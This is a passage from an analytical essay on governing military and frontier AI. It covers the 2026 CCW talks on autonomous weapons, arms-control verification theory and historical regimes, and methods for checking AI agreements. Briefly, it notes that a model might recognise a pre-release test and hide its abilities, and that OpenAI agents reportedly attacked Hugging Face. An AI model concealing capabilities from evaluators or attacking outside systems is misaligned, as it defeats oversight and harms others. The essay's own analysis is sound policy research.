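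The larger European powers' position by the end is less clear. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany, along with Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the states that opposed a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany may have been willing to open negotiations while hoping for a mild result, or one of the reports may be wrong. If the list is right, other states shared the reluctance for which Russia and the United States received most of the blame.

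The compromise proposal appears to be the one a clear majority supported early in the week. The decision took its 2028 deadline from that proposal and its ten days a year from the American one. This gives the experts a total of 20 days, fewer than they would have had under any of the three proposals. Money is unlikely to be the main reason for the shorter time, since a ten-day session would cost an estimated $348,700.

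### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The most detailed account of the closed talks is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. He describes a proposal that became slightly weaker with each new version.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
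| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that sets out existing law and adds rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably become a protocol, then one with binding and non-binding "elements" |
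| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

In the final hours, "negotiate" was changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. Governments that agree to negotiate commit to bargaining over a text that they may then have to accept, while "elaborate" can describe drafting with no agreement in view. Without "prohibitions and restrictions", the text no longer had to contain a limit. Løvold says Russia reportedly objected to both original expressions. He also repeats a corridor rumour that Russia's chief delegate had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

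Other evidence supports the general course of events. Thöni told AFP that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and that the conference had settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). A draft that Reuters saw on Friday contained the phrase "progressively develop further rules", which fits Løvold's description of that afternoon's version. Reuters also reported that Russia repeatedly took the floor that day with objections and small amendments (The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). The official document does not contain "negotiate". Løvold is the only source for the exact times and the story about Moscow's instructions.

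Løvold's headline blames the United States as much as Russia, which is more doubtful. Antena 3 reported that diplomats had told The Guardian that Russia obstructed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, whereas the American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept. On the 0-to-10 scale, the United States may have been willing to accept a little more than Russia, but Russia's limit determined the outcome. Løvold also says that the instrument has "no clear content", which is a little harsh, because the mandate specifies that its subject is how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice.

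The governments that wanted a treaty kept accepting weaker versions because they had more to lose from failure. The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so a conference that ended without a decision would have left them with no talks. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said on the Friday, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands." He was probably right, but a government that says so tells its opponents that it will accept almost any text. Russia could accept ending without a decision, which strengthened its position as the night went on.

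### A full or an empty glass

The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday. Over the next two years the experts are to write their instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will also consider whether humanitarian law needs further development. Their first session runs from 1 to 5 March 2027 and their second from 30 August to 3 September. They must agree on their report by consensus, and the parties will receive it in 2028.

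Nakamitsu called the mandate a "significant achievement", but conceded that it could be viewed optimistically or pessimistically. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu argued that the way to one was "still open", Anews reported. Thöni, who had kept the conference from collapsing, was pleased that the parties had agreed to start writing an international instrument after more than ten years of discussion. He said the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states can regulate.

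The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, as it had wanted an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. But it took some encouragement from the number of states that had spoken in favour of negotiating. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to binding rules. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Los Angeles Times that governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

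The text gives some support to the hopeful reading. The experts must now draft a whole instrument rather than just its elements, and for the first time their mandate includes saying whether it should be a binding protocol. Their deadline is three years earlier than the one the United States proposed.

But earlier documents make this look like a smaller step. The word "elaborate" had already appeared in the 2021 mandate, and in a 2024 submission to the UN, the US government wrote that the 2023 mandate "clearly orients" the group's work towards producing an instrument. Washington therefore gave up little when it agreed to the word in 2026. Any party can still block the text, the recommendation on its legal form or the adoption of a protocol in 2028. The sceptics have the better case unless Russia and the United States change their positions, and the mandate gives neither country a new reason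 to do so.

An early sign would be whether the 2027 drafts restore the ban on unpredictable weapons. This is the prohibition a reluctant military power could most easily accept, because no armed force has much use for a weapon that might attack its own troops. If it fails again, a binding protocol in 2028 is very unlikely.

### American and Russian reasons

The American government gave its reasons in a working paper on 4 November. The government argued that a non-binding text is easier to revise as technology and military practice change, and that states can apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

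The Biden administration also made these arguments. In 2023, its State Department said it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a treaty because states still had basic disagreements. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the government feared that a treaty would hobble useful, even life-saving technology in the countries that complied.

The objection about compliance, that a treaty would handicap only the states that kept it, comes partly from mistrust. The argument that autonomous weapons can protect civilians concerns states' interest in having them, so more confidence-building would not address it, though evidence about how the weapons perform in war might.

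The claim that a non-binding text is quicker is hard to reconcile with the American timetable, which allowed three years for a first version and five for the whole mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch responded that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, RBC-Ukraine reported. Her figure is plausible for states that already agree on the aim, but those in Geneva did not.

The United States also told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons in their meetings that week, but it still would not accept a binding treaty. These positions are compatible because the United States was willing to discuss human control as a political principle between two leaders, who could decide later what it meant, but not to write it into law with 126 other governments.

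Russia maintains that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that new restrictions are unnecessary. It also accused the EU of politicizing the talks, according to the Russian news site The Insider. The legal argument has substance, because an armed force may not attack civilians with any weapon, and one that cannot aim a system at lawful targets already has a duty not to use it.

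However, a general rule leaves each government to judge its own weapons. Two armies could test the same drone, find that it misidentifies one target in 50, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the law allows it. A specific rule could settle the question in advance. Governments took this approach in 1995, when they adopted a CCW protocol against lasers designed to blind people, although the law of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

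### The vote of 163 states

On 29 October, three weeks before the conference opened, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly voted on the same question in New York. The committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all member states, approved a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

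About 92% of the governments that voted were therefore in favour, and fewer than 3% were opposed. The resolution passed easily in New York, but in Geneva a single objection was enough to keep the word "negotiate" out of the mandate. The Assembly has 65 more members than the convention, but the results differed mainly because the two bodies have different decision rules.

The figure of 163 overstates the demand for a treaty. The resolution called for an instrument, which need not be binding, whereas Reuters reported that about 100 states favoured binding rules. Governments also risk little by voting for a disarmament resolution in the Assembly, since these resolutions do not bind anyone. Some of the governments that voted yes might have objected once negotiators began to discuss particular weapons, and Russia's earlier objection spared them from having to do so.

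Support was already at this level in December 2024, when the full Assembly adopted an earlier resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. The main change since then is that the United States and Israel have joined the opponents. The Assembly's majority is large and stable, but it still does not include the states whose agreement the CCW needs.

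China's position could matter most if Russia dropped its objections. China abstained in October, but in Geneva it was among the governments that said they supported a new protocol or were at least open to one, according to Antena 3. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". As long as Russia is certain to object, China can sound willing without having to show whether it would accept a limit.

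### The case for consensus

Several of the states best able to build autonomous weapons voted against the resolution or abstained. A majority could write strict rules without them, but those rules would not cover the weapons that worry people most. The United States, Russia, China and Israel all belong to the CCW, and they keep attending partly because the veto lets them discuss their own weapons without the risk of being outvoted.

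Japan's government made this argument to the UN in 2024, saying that rules need agreement among all the states concerned, including those with advanced technology, to work in a severe security environment. 日本時事新聞 explains the worry that a protocol without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would restrict Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

Consensus can also improve the quality of a text. In its 2024 submission, the United States pointed out that delegations to the expert group routinely include military, technical and legal specialists. Engineers and officers who know how a targeting system works can spot a rule that would be impossible to apply. They are less likely to come, or to speak openly, if their government expects to be bound against its will.

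This last reason is weaker than it sounds, because each of the convention's protocols binds only the states that join it. Russia could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then declined to join. A government that blocks a treaty it would never have to obey must be worried about something else, such as the stigma a ban would attach to its weapons or the difficulty of selling them to countries that had joined. Besides protecting the objector's own freedom, the veto prevents willing states from using the convention to limit themselves.

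The protocol on blinding lasers is the best evidence that consensus can work. The parties adopted it by consensus in 1995, before any army had used such lasers in war, and by May 2026 it had 111 members, including the United States, Russia and China. If a majority had gone ahead alone, it might have produced a stricter text that fewer of the important states joined. Antena 3 notes that the parties have not agreed to restrict another weapon in the 30 years since. They did adopt a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Governments that lost patience have made treaties elsewhere.

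Blinding lasers were an easier case, however. Few generals thought they needed them, so even the most reluctant government wanted fairly strong restrictions. Autonomous weapons could act faster, reduce casualties among a country's own soldiers and keep working when jamming cuts drones off from their pilots. Armed forces have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to Reuters. Each year of use gives more armies a reason to keep them, so the strongest text everyone can accept may be weaker in 2028 than in 2026.

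## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Even if the CCW's parties ban some autonomous weapons in 2028, each will want to know whether the others are obeying the ban. Verified restraint, a limit that the other side can check, is the highest of the five levels of commitment, and no government has yet accepted such a limit on AI. A major obstacle is that the access a government needs to check on a rival would also help it spy on that rival.

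### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually be better off if they agree to limit their weapons and save the money. The common explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But a government can prove that it isn't cheating by opening its bases and factories to inspectors, who cost far less than weapons. Coe and Vaynman's explanation has five steps:

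1. A government will keep to a limit only if the other side is likely enough to catch it cheating. The more it could gain by cheating, the higher this chance has to be.
2. Satellites and spies give the other side some chance of catching it without its cooperation. If that chance is high enough, the two can agree to a limit without inspections.
3. If it isn't, the government has to let inspectors in, and there is a minimum amount that they must see.
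4. Inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with the limit, such as where a base is poorly defended. If they learn too much, their own government will do better by attacking or rearming than by keeping the agreement. There is therefore also a maximum amount that they can safely see.
5. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection will do, and the two sides make no agreement.

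Without the problem in the fourth step, the model implies that rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this argument. They limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, which civilian factories could quickly start making for war. Inspectors could have checked those factories, but Britain feared that they would also discover how small its military stocks had become.

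Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

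The theory is weaker in practice because a government that simply doesn't want a limit can also say that inspections would endanger its security, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the concern is sincere.

### An example with ten data centres

Suppose countries A and B promise not to train AI models above a certain size, and A wants to inspect B's ten data centres. B would gain 6 points from a secret training run that A missed, but lose 4 if A found it and the agreement collapsed. The run would take up one data centre, and A would visit randomly chosen centres without warning.

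If A visits five, it has a 50% chance of finding the run. B then gains 1 point on average by cheating (0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4), so it cheats. If A visits six, B's average gain falls to zero. A therefore needs at least six visits.

But each visit also teaches A something about B's chips, training methods and security. Suppose A could gain 1 point per visit by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it had learned, and keeping the agreement is worth 4 points to A. After more than four visits, A would do better to break it, so B will allow four at most. A needs six, so they reach no agreement, although both wanted one.

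Either of two changes would solve this problem. If special equipment hid half of what A would otherwise learn, B could safely allow eight visits, and any number from six to eight would work. Alternatively, if B had less to gain by cheating, with a secret run worth 2 points instead of 6, four visits would be enough to deter it.

The United States and the Soviet Union limited what inspectors could learn when they negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in 1987. American negotiators first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, until officials in Washington realized that they couldn't accept this at their own factories. The negotiators then proposed inspecting only one production site, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type but revealed no technical details of permitted missiles.

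Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could also inspect a state and report only whether it had complied. Rivals have accepted other forms of inspection. European states did so under the 1986 Stockholm agreement, and Argentina and Brazil did so through a joint nuclear agency.

### Large training runs

The AI activity that inspectors could check most easily is the training of very large models, because it needs thousands of specialized chips running for months. Those chips fill buildings and use a great deal of electricity. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts to work out how one government could check such work in another country. They break the task into four questions:

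- Did each data centre do the work that its owner declared?
- Did that work obey the rules?
- Did the data centre also do work that its owner did not declare?
- Does the country have data centres that it did not declare?

Anyone trying to cheat will look for the question that inspectors are worst at answering, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest part.

Inspectors could start with power meters. If a company declares work that should take 60% of its chips' capacity but the meters suggest 90%, it would have to explain the difference. Inspectors could also pick random sections of a training run, repeat them on a secure computer and compare the results with those the company declared. They could track chips from the factory onwards to find hidden data centres.

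If the meters are accurate only to within 5%, a company with 100,000 chips could still hide the work of 5,000. It could also hide a training run by spreading it over many small sites. As chips and training methods improve, a company will be able to do more with the computing it hides, so Baker and colleagues don't expect verification to hold AI below a fixed level forever. They see it as a way to watch the most advanced systems closely enough for governments to prepare defences before others catch up.

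Power readings reveal little, but repeating part of a training run requires the company's code, data and model weights. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone who copies them has the model. The secure computer would therefore have to let inspectors learn almost nothing beyond whether the results matched.

### Tests before release

In a test before release, an inspector would see a model's answers to a set of questions, or only its score. The company could cheat by submitting a safer model than the one it planned to release. The model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use.

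The company doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the tester has two reasons to keep its questions secret. The company could train the model to pass them, and a good question about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes that rivals jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. A company would first publish a cryptographic commitment, which is a short code calculated from its model. The code reveals nothing about the model, but any change to the model would change the code. The company would later load the model into the data centre, where computers would confirm that the code matched, run a secret test and release only the result.

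A simpler version already exists in some chips that offer "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner while a program runs. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. These methods can prevent a company from swapping models, but they can't detect when a model recognizes the test and hides its abilities.

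### Human control of weapons

Human control of weapons is the hardest of these to check. One software setting could determine whether a drone waits for an operator's approval or fires by itself, and the drone would look the same either way. An inspector could visit the control room, read the manuals and watch officers approve every shot in an exercise without learning whether the drone can also fire without approval. Even if the inspector read the drone's code, the army could install a different version the next day. It would have the most reason to do so in a war, when jamming cut the drones off from their operators and the inspectors had left.

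Reading the code would also show a rival how the drone recognizes its targets, and therefore how to fool it. Inspectors would need almost complete access, but the army could safely show them almost nothing. To check the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons, inspectors would have to examine the systems that carry launch orders. The Shenzhen understanding would extend those checks to other weapons capable of major military action.

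Cryptographic commitments might help after an incident. A navy could publish a code for each day's weapon records without revealing the records. If one of its guns shot down a foreign aircraft by mistake, the navy could release the record for that hour. The code would prove that nobody had altered the record since the navy published the code, but not that the record was accurate to begin with.

### What is ready and what needs years of work

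Harack and colleagues reviewed research in cryptography, machine learning and international relations, and judged how well governments could check compliance with several kinds of agreement. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that companies will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. The table gives some of their ratings.

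| Agreement | Could governments check it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared AI project | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

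The agreements that governments can already check involve giving or sharing something, while methods for checking agreements that would limit what a rival does still need work. Harack and colleagues left out agreements that only state beliefs or intentions, because nobody can verify an intention.

Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four of their questions. Three rely on people: protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. These are closest to ready because they need little new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini, so a company would have to keep many people quiet about a secret project. But fewer people could be needed as AI takes over more of the work, and a government can limit a secret project to a few people it trusts and watches.

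The other three methods rely on hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect a determined cheat to get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. Even then, governments might need to install millions of devices. Replacing insecure chips could cost more. Four million new chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

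The two studies differ most over confidential computing. Harack and colleagues think compliance checks could start quickly because some leading chips support it. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, and cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses that researchers found in 2024 in its own and a competitor's security technology. Baker and colleagues' caution seems justified, because the government being checked owns the chips and can take them apart. Harack and colleagues partly concede the point by listing resistance to very sophisticated attacks among their research priorities.

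Both studies conclude that governments could eventually check compliance with rules on large data centres. The studies are not independent, because Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-wrote both. Baker's is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers what AI governance could take from each of the tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The comparison works better for chips than for models. Inspectors can count chips, just as they count and weigh nuclear material, but anyone with access to a model can copy it in minutes and leave the original in place. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

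### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

People who build the most advanced AI systems have asked for such tools themselves. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, signed it (Nolan, 2026). A few days later, Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 and noted that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

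The letter's signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They used "automated AI development" to mean AI systems building better AI systems. They wanted governments to be able to slow development if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. But like rival states, companies that slow down can't see whether their competitors have done the same.

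The letter is a request and commits no one to a limit. It went to only one government. A system designed by American agencies alone would do little to reassure Beijing, which would suspect that the sensors were being used to spy. Harack et al. and Baker et al. both recommend that rivals vet the equipment together. This work could begin before the two sides agreed on any limit, and it would give American and Chinese engineers something more concrete to do than exchange views.

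### Verify first or pledge first?

Some experts think that governments should not commit themselves until they can check one another's compliance. Harack and colleagues argue that an agreement is unlikely to change states' behavior much if nobody can detect a breach. Baker and colleagues add that one-sided restraint could leave the more honest state at a disadvantage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post responding to the employees' letter, amodo claims that verification would let both countries slow down without naive trust.

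Others see value in pledges that nobody can check. A pledge can change planning inside a government, because officials who want to buy a forbidden weapon must get it past lawyers and budget committees who know about the promise. Hiding the project also costs money and slows it down, and anyone who works on it could expose it. If someone does, the government has to answer for breaking its word as well as for the weapon.

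Verification also achieves little if nobody acts on what inspectors find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to confront cheating because it wants to protect the agreement. The 1987 missile treaty partly supports this complaint. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but did not withdraw until 2019.

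Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that each camp is right about different commitments. A state needs little watching when it has little to gain by cheating, so an unchecked pledge may be enough to stop it from handing nuclear launch decisions to a machine. A promise not to attempt a secret training run would need much closer checking, because such a run could bring a lasting advantage.

In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that the history between two rivals also matters. When political change makes the future uncertain, states that have relied on informal understandings tend to choose lightly monitored agreements, while those that expect deception choose intensive verification. The United States and China look more like states that expect deception.

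### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is the best test of a pledge without verification. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

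This is strong evidence against relying on a pledge to restrain a determined government. It also casts doubt on the idea that large projects are hard to keep secret. The Soviet programme involved far more people than worked on GPT-4 or Gemini, yet it stayed largely hidden for about 15 years before an insider exposed it. Iraq's biological weapons programme came to light after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Whistleblowers can reveal what inspectors and satellites miss, but nobody can predict when they will.

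Defenders of the convention point to the countries that did not build biological weapons. CBW Events (2026), which reports on the convention's meetings, notes that they have not spread as many commentators feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. That is plausible, because the treaty made the weapons shameful as well as illegal. But biological weapons are also hard to control on a battlefield, and the United States had given up its own in 1969, before the treaty existed. Many governments may have complied because they had little use for the weapons. Armed forces and companies have far more use for advanced AI, so the convention's record probably makes AI limits that nobody checks look safer than they would be.

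Governments later tried to add verification, negotiating for years over a protocol for declarations and visits until the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said that the protocol would not reliably catch cheating and would endanger the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it failed both requirements. Biology makes both problems worse, because a small laboratory can produce a dangerous agent with the same equipment that others use to make vaccines.

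The parties did not put verification back on their agenda until 2022, when they set up a working group. By August 2026, more than 50 years after governments made the pledge, the group had provisionally settled most of a draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the verification section mostly lists possible topics for future discussion. The group had one five-day session left, in December, and the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that the whole process could implode if it failed.

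## Institutional designs that turned talks into obligations

Governments have turned talks into binding obligations in several areas, although the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention still disagree about how to verify a commitment made in 1972. European states made a voluntary exchange of information compulsory and added inspections. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspectorate. Governments worried about the ozone layer signed a treaty with almost no obligations, then agreed on limits two years later. Opponents of landmines left a forum where a few countries could block an agreement and negotiated a treaty elsewhere.

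In each case politics was also changing in the negotiators' favour, so the design may deserve less credit than it gets. One way to separate the two is to check whether governments had rejected the same design before the politics changed. If they had, the design was not enough by itself.

### From voluntary notice to inspection on demand

Neither superpower much wanted the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 to provide for notices of military exercises. Darilek (1998) writes that neutral and non-aligned European states championed the notices because they resented being excluded from the arms talks between the two alliances in Vienna.

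In 1983 the Helsinki states agreed that a follow-up conference in Stockholm had to produce measures that were militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and that covered Soviet territory as far as the Urals. The conference opened in January 1984, but for 18 months the two sides mainly debated its purpose. The Soviet bloc wanted declarations and NATO wanted concrete measures, according to the introductory history in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986).

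The breakthrough came in August 1986, when Moscow sent the chief of its general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, to tell the conference that it would accept inspections on Soviet territory. The delegates had to finish by 19 September but needed a little longer, so they stopped the conference clock that evening and adopted the text on the 22nd.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
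| Notice | 21 days, for more than 25,000 troops | 42 days, for 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Observers | If the host chose to invite them | Compulsory invitation from 17,000 troops |
| Very large exercises | No restriction | Over 40,000 troops, only if announced by the previous November; over 75,000, a year earlier still |
| Inspection | None | On demand, with no right of refusal |

The *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) allowed a state that doubted another's compliance to name an area it wanted to inspect. The host had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to finish their work. The host could dispute the reasons for the inspection but could not delay it on those grounds. To protect secrets, no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, and inspectors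 could not enter sensitive military sites. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspectors could see enough to detect a hidden army without learning enough to help an attacker.

The first test came in 1987, when American intelligence suspected that a Soviet exercise near Minsk involved more than the announced 15,000 troops, a number too small to require observers. Four US officers inspected the area for two days by jeep and helicopter and found that the exercise was no larger than announced. The Soviet Union later inspected an exercise in Turkey. A West German officer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987) said that NATO's observers had learned little new about Warsaw Pact forces. It mattered more to him that everyone had carried out the terms without arguments.

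Stockholm created only a duty to notify, by the test used earlier for missile launches, because a state could still hold an exercise of any size if it planned far enough ahead. Within a few years, the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped tanks, artillery and aircraft, and later versions of the Stockholm rules, known as the Vienna Document, limited how often states could hold large exercises. European governments went from exchanging information to accepting verified limits in about 15 years.

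Politics explains the timing of the agreement, since NATO had proposed inspections in the conference's first week and the Soviet Union accepted them only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Moscow also wanted something in return. In the Los Angeles Times article *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*, an American delegate said the Soviets hoped for a European disarmament conference and knew they would not get one without a deal in Stockholm. But the design of the talks affected what the deal contained. The terms of 1983 had made a purely declaratory text hard to defend, so once Gorbachev wanted an agreement, it had to include verification.

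The arrangement broke down when hostility returned. Russia suspended verification visits in January 2022 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023), and by March 2023 it had stopped sharing data about its forces, although it did not renounce the Vienna Document (Rosa Hernández, 2023). The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) still describes it as binding on all 57 participating states, but Zagorski (2024) writes that it is not operational in practice during the war in Ukraine.

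*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) recommends the Vienna Document as a model for openness about military AI. The notices and calendars would transfer well enough, but the inspections would not, because inspectors who can count tanks can't see what a drone's software allows it to do.

### A joint inspectorate for two rivals

Argentina and Brazil spent the 1970s developing nuclear technology outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and by the early 1980s each had a secret programme to enrich uranium. The archival study *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (Bandarra, 2025) found that West German diplomats had already suggested a South American inspectorate in 1974 and that the US congressman Paul Findley had proposed mutual inspections in 1977. Argentina liked Findley's plan, but Brazil dismissed it as one citizen's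 initiative. Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, had written on a memorandum in 1974 that nuclear cooperation with Argentina would have to wait until the two countries settled their other disputes, above all the one over the Itaipu dam.

Argentina and Brazil settled the dam dispute in 1979. The following year their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, and in 1982 Brazil quietly helped Argentina in its war with Britain over the Falkland Islands. Civilian government returned to Argentina in 1983 and to Brazil in 1985. When the new presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, first met, Alfonsín asked to visit the dam, according to Americas Quarterly (2015).

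The next steps were close to the sequence that advocates of confidence-building describe. In 1985 the presidents set up a joint nuclear group. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it met every 120 days, alternating between the two countries, and its experts exchanged technical information. In August 1986, a Brazilian newspaper revealed shafts at Serra do Cachimbo that seemed to be meant for a nuclear test. Alfonsín could have ended the talks, but according to the Wilson Center, he invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, the enrichment plant that most worried Brazil. Sarney went in 1987, and Alfonsín visited Brazil's own plant at Iperó the next year. The visits taught the presidents little about enriching uranium, but each host gave up the secrecy of a sensitive site, which made the invitation a credible signal.

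Sarney could not go further because his armed forces resisted. His successor, Fernando Collor, shut down the secret programme, and in 1990 he threw a spadeful of lime into the test site. Meanwhile, experts from Brazil and Argentina had drafted a common system for accounting for nuclear material. They expected each country's nuclear agency to inspect the other's facilities.

Negotiators then saw that a measurement error could cause a diplomatic dispute under this plan. If a Brazilian inspector found two kilograms less uranium in an Argentine store than the books showed, the Brazilian agency would have to either accuse a neighbouring government or keep quiet, even though the cause might be a faulty scale. To avoid such confrontations, the two countries created a separate body in 1991, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Its inspectors still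 come from both countries, but they answer to the agency, which can ask for a recount before any minister hears of the discrepancy.

ABACC also acts as a buffer between the two countries and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects alongside it under a four-way agreement. A Brazilian naval officer compared it to cotton packed between two crystals. Brazil feared that foreign inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and having a regional agency involved made their visits easier to accept. The IAEA took about three years to trust ABACC's technical work. ABACC now carries out more than 100 inspections a year at 75 facilities.

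Brazil had rejected mutual inspection in 1977, so the idea alone clearly did not produce the agreement. It is partly true that by 1991 neither government wanted a bomb and the inspectors were only confirming a decision already made, but the visits began while Brazil's military programme was still running. The Wilson Center's *Brazil, Argentina, and the Road to the NPT* credits the emerging system of inspections with helping civilian leaders take the nuclear programmes out of military hands. The design probably deserves more credit for what happened afterwards. Both countries joined the NPT in the 1990s, and ABACC has kept working through 35 years of changing governments.

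This is the best historical case for the argument that trust can lead to verified restraint, but it is less encouraging for the United States and China because they have not settled their equivalent of the dam dispute.

### Framework first, limits later

In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, but the treaty did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. These gases were found in refrigerators and spray cans.

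Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. American companies also had reason to want foreign competitors under the same rules, because the United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans. In 1986 the largest producer, DuPont, said it could support international limits. Given this pressure, governments might have agreed on limits even without the earlier convention, though probably not in two years. The convention had given them a place to negotiate and a habit of reviewing the science together. When governments signed the protocol, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole.

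The design did more of its work after 1987, when the protocol grew from a partial cut into a near-total phase-out. Four of its rules explain much of this:

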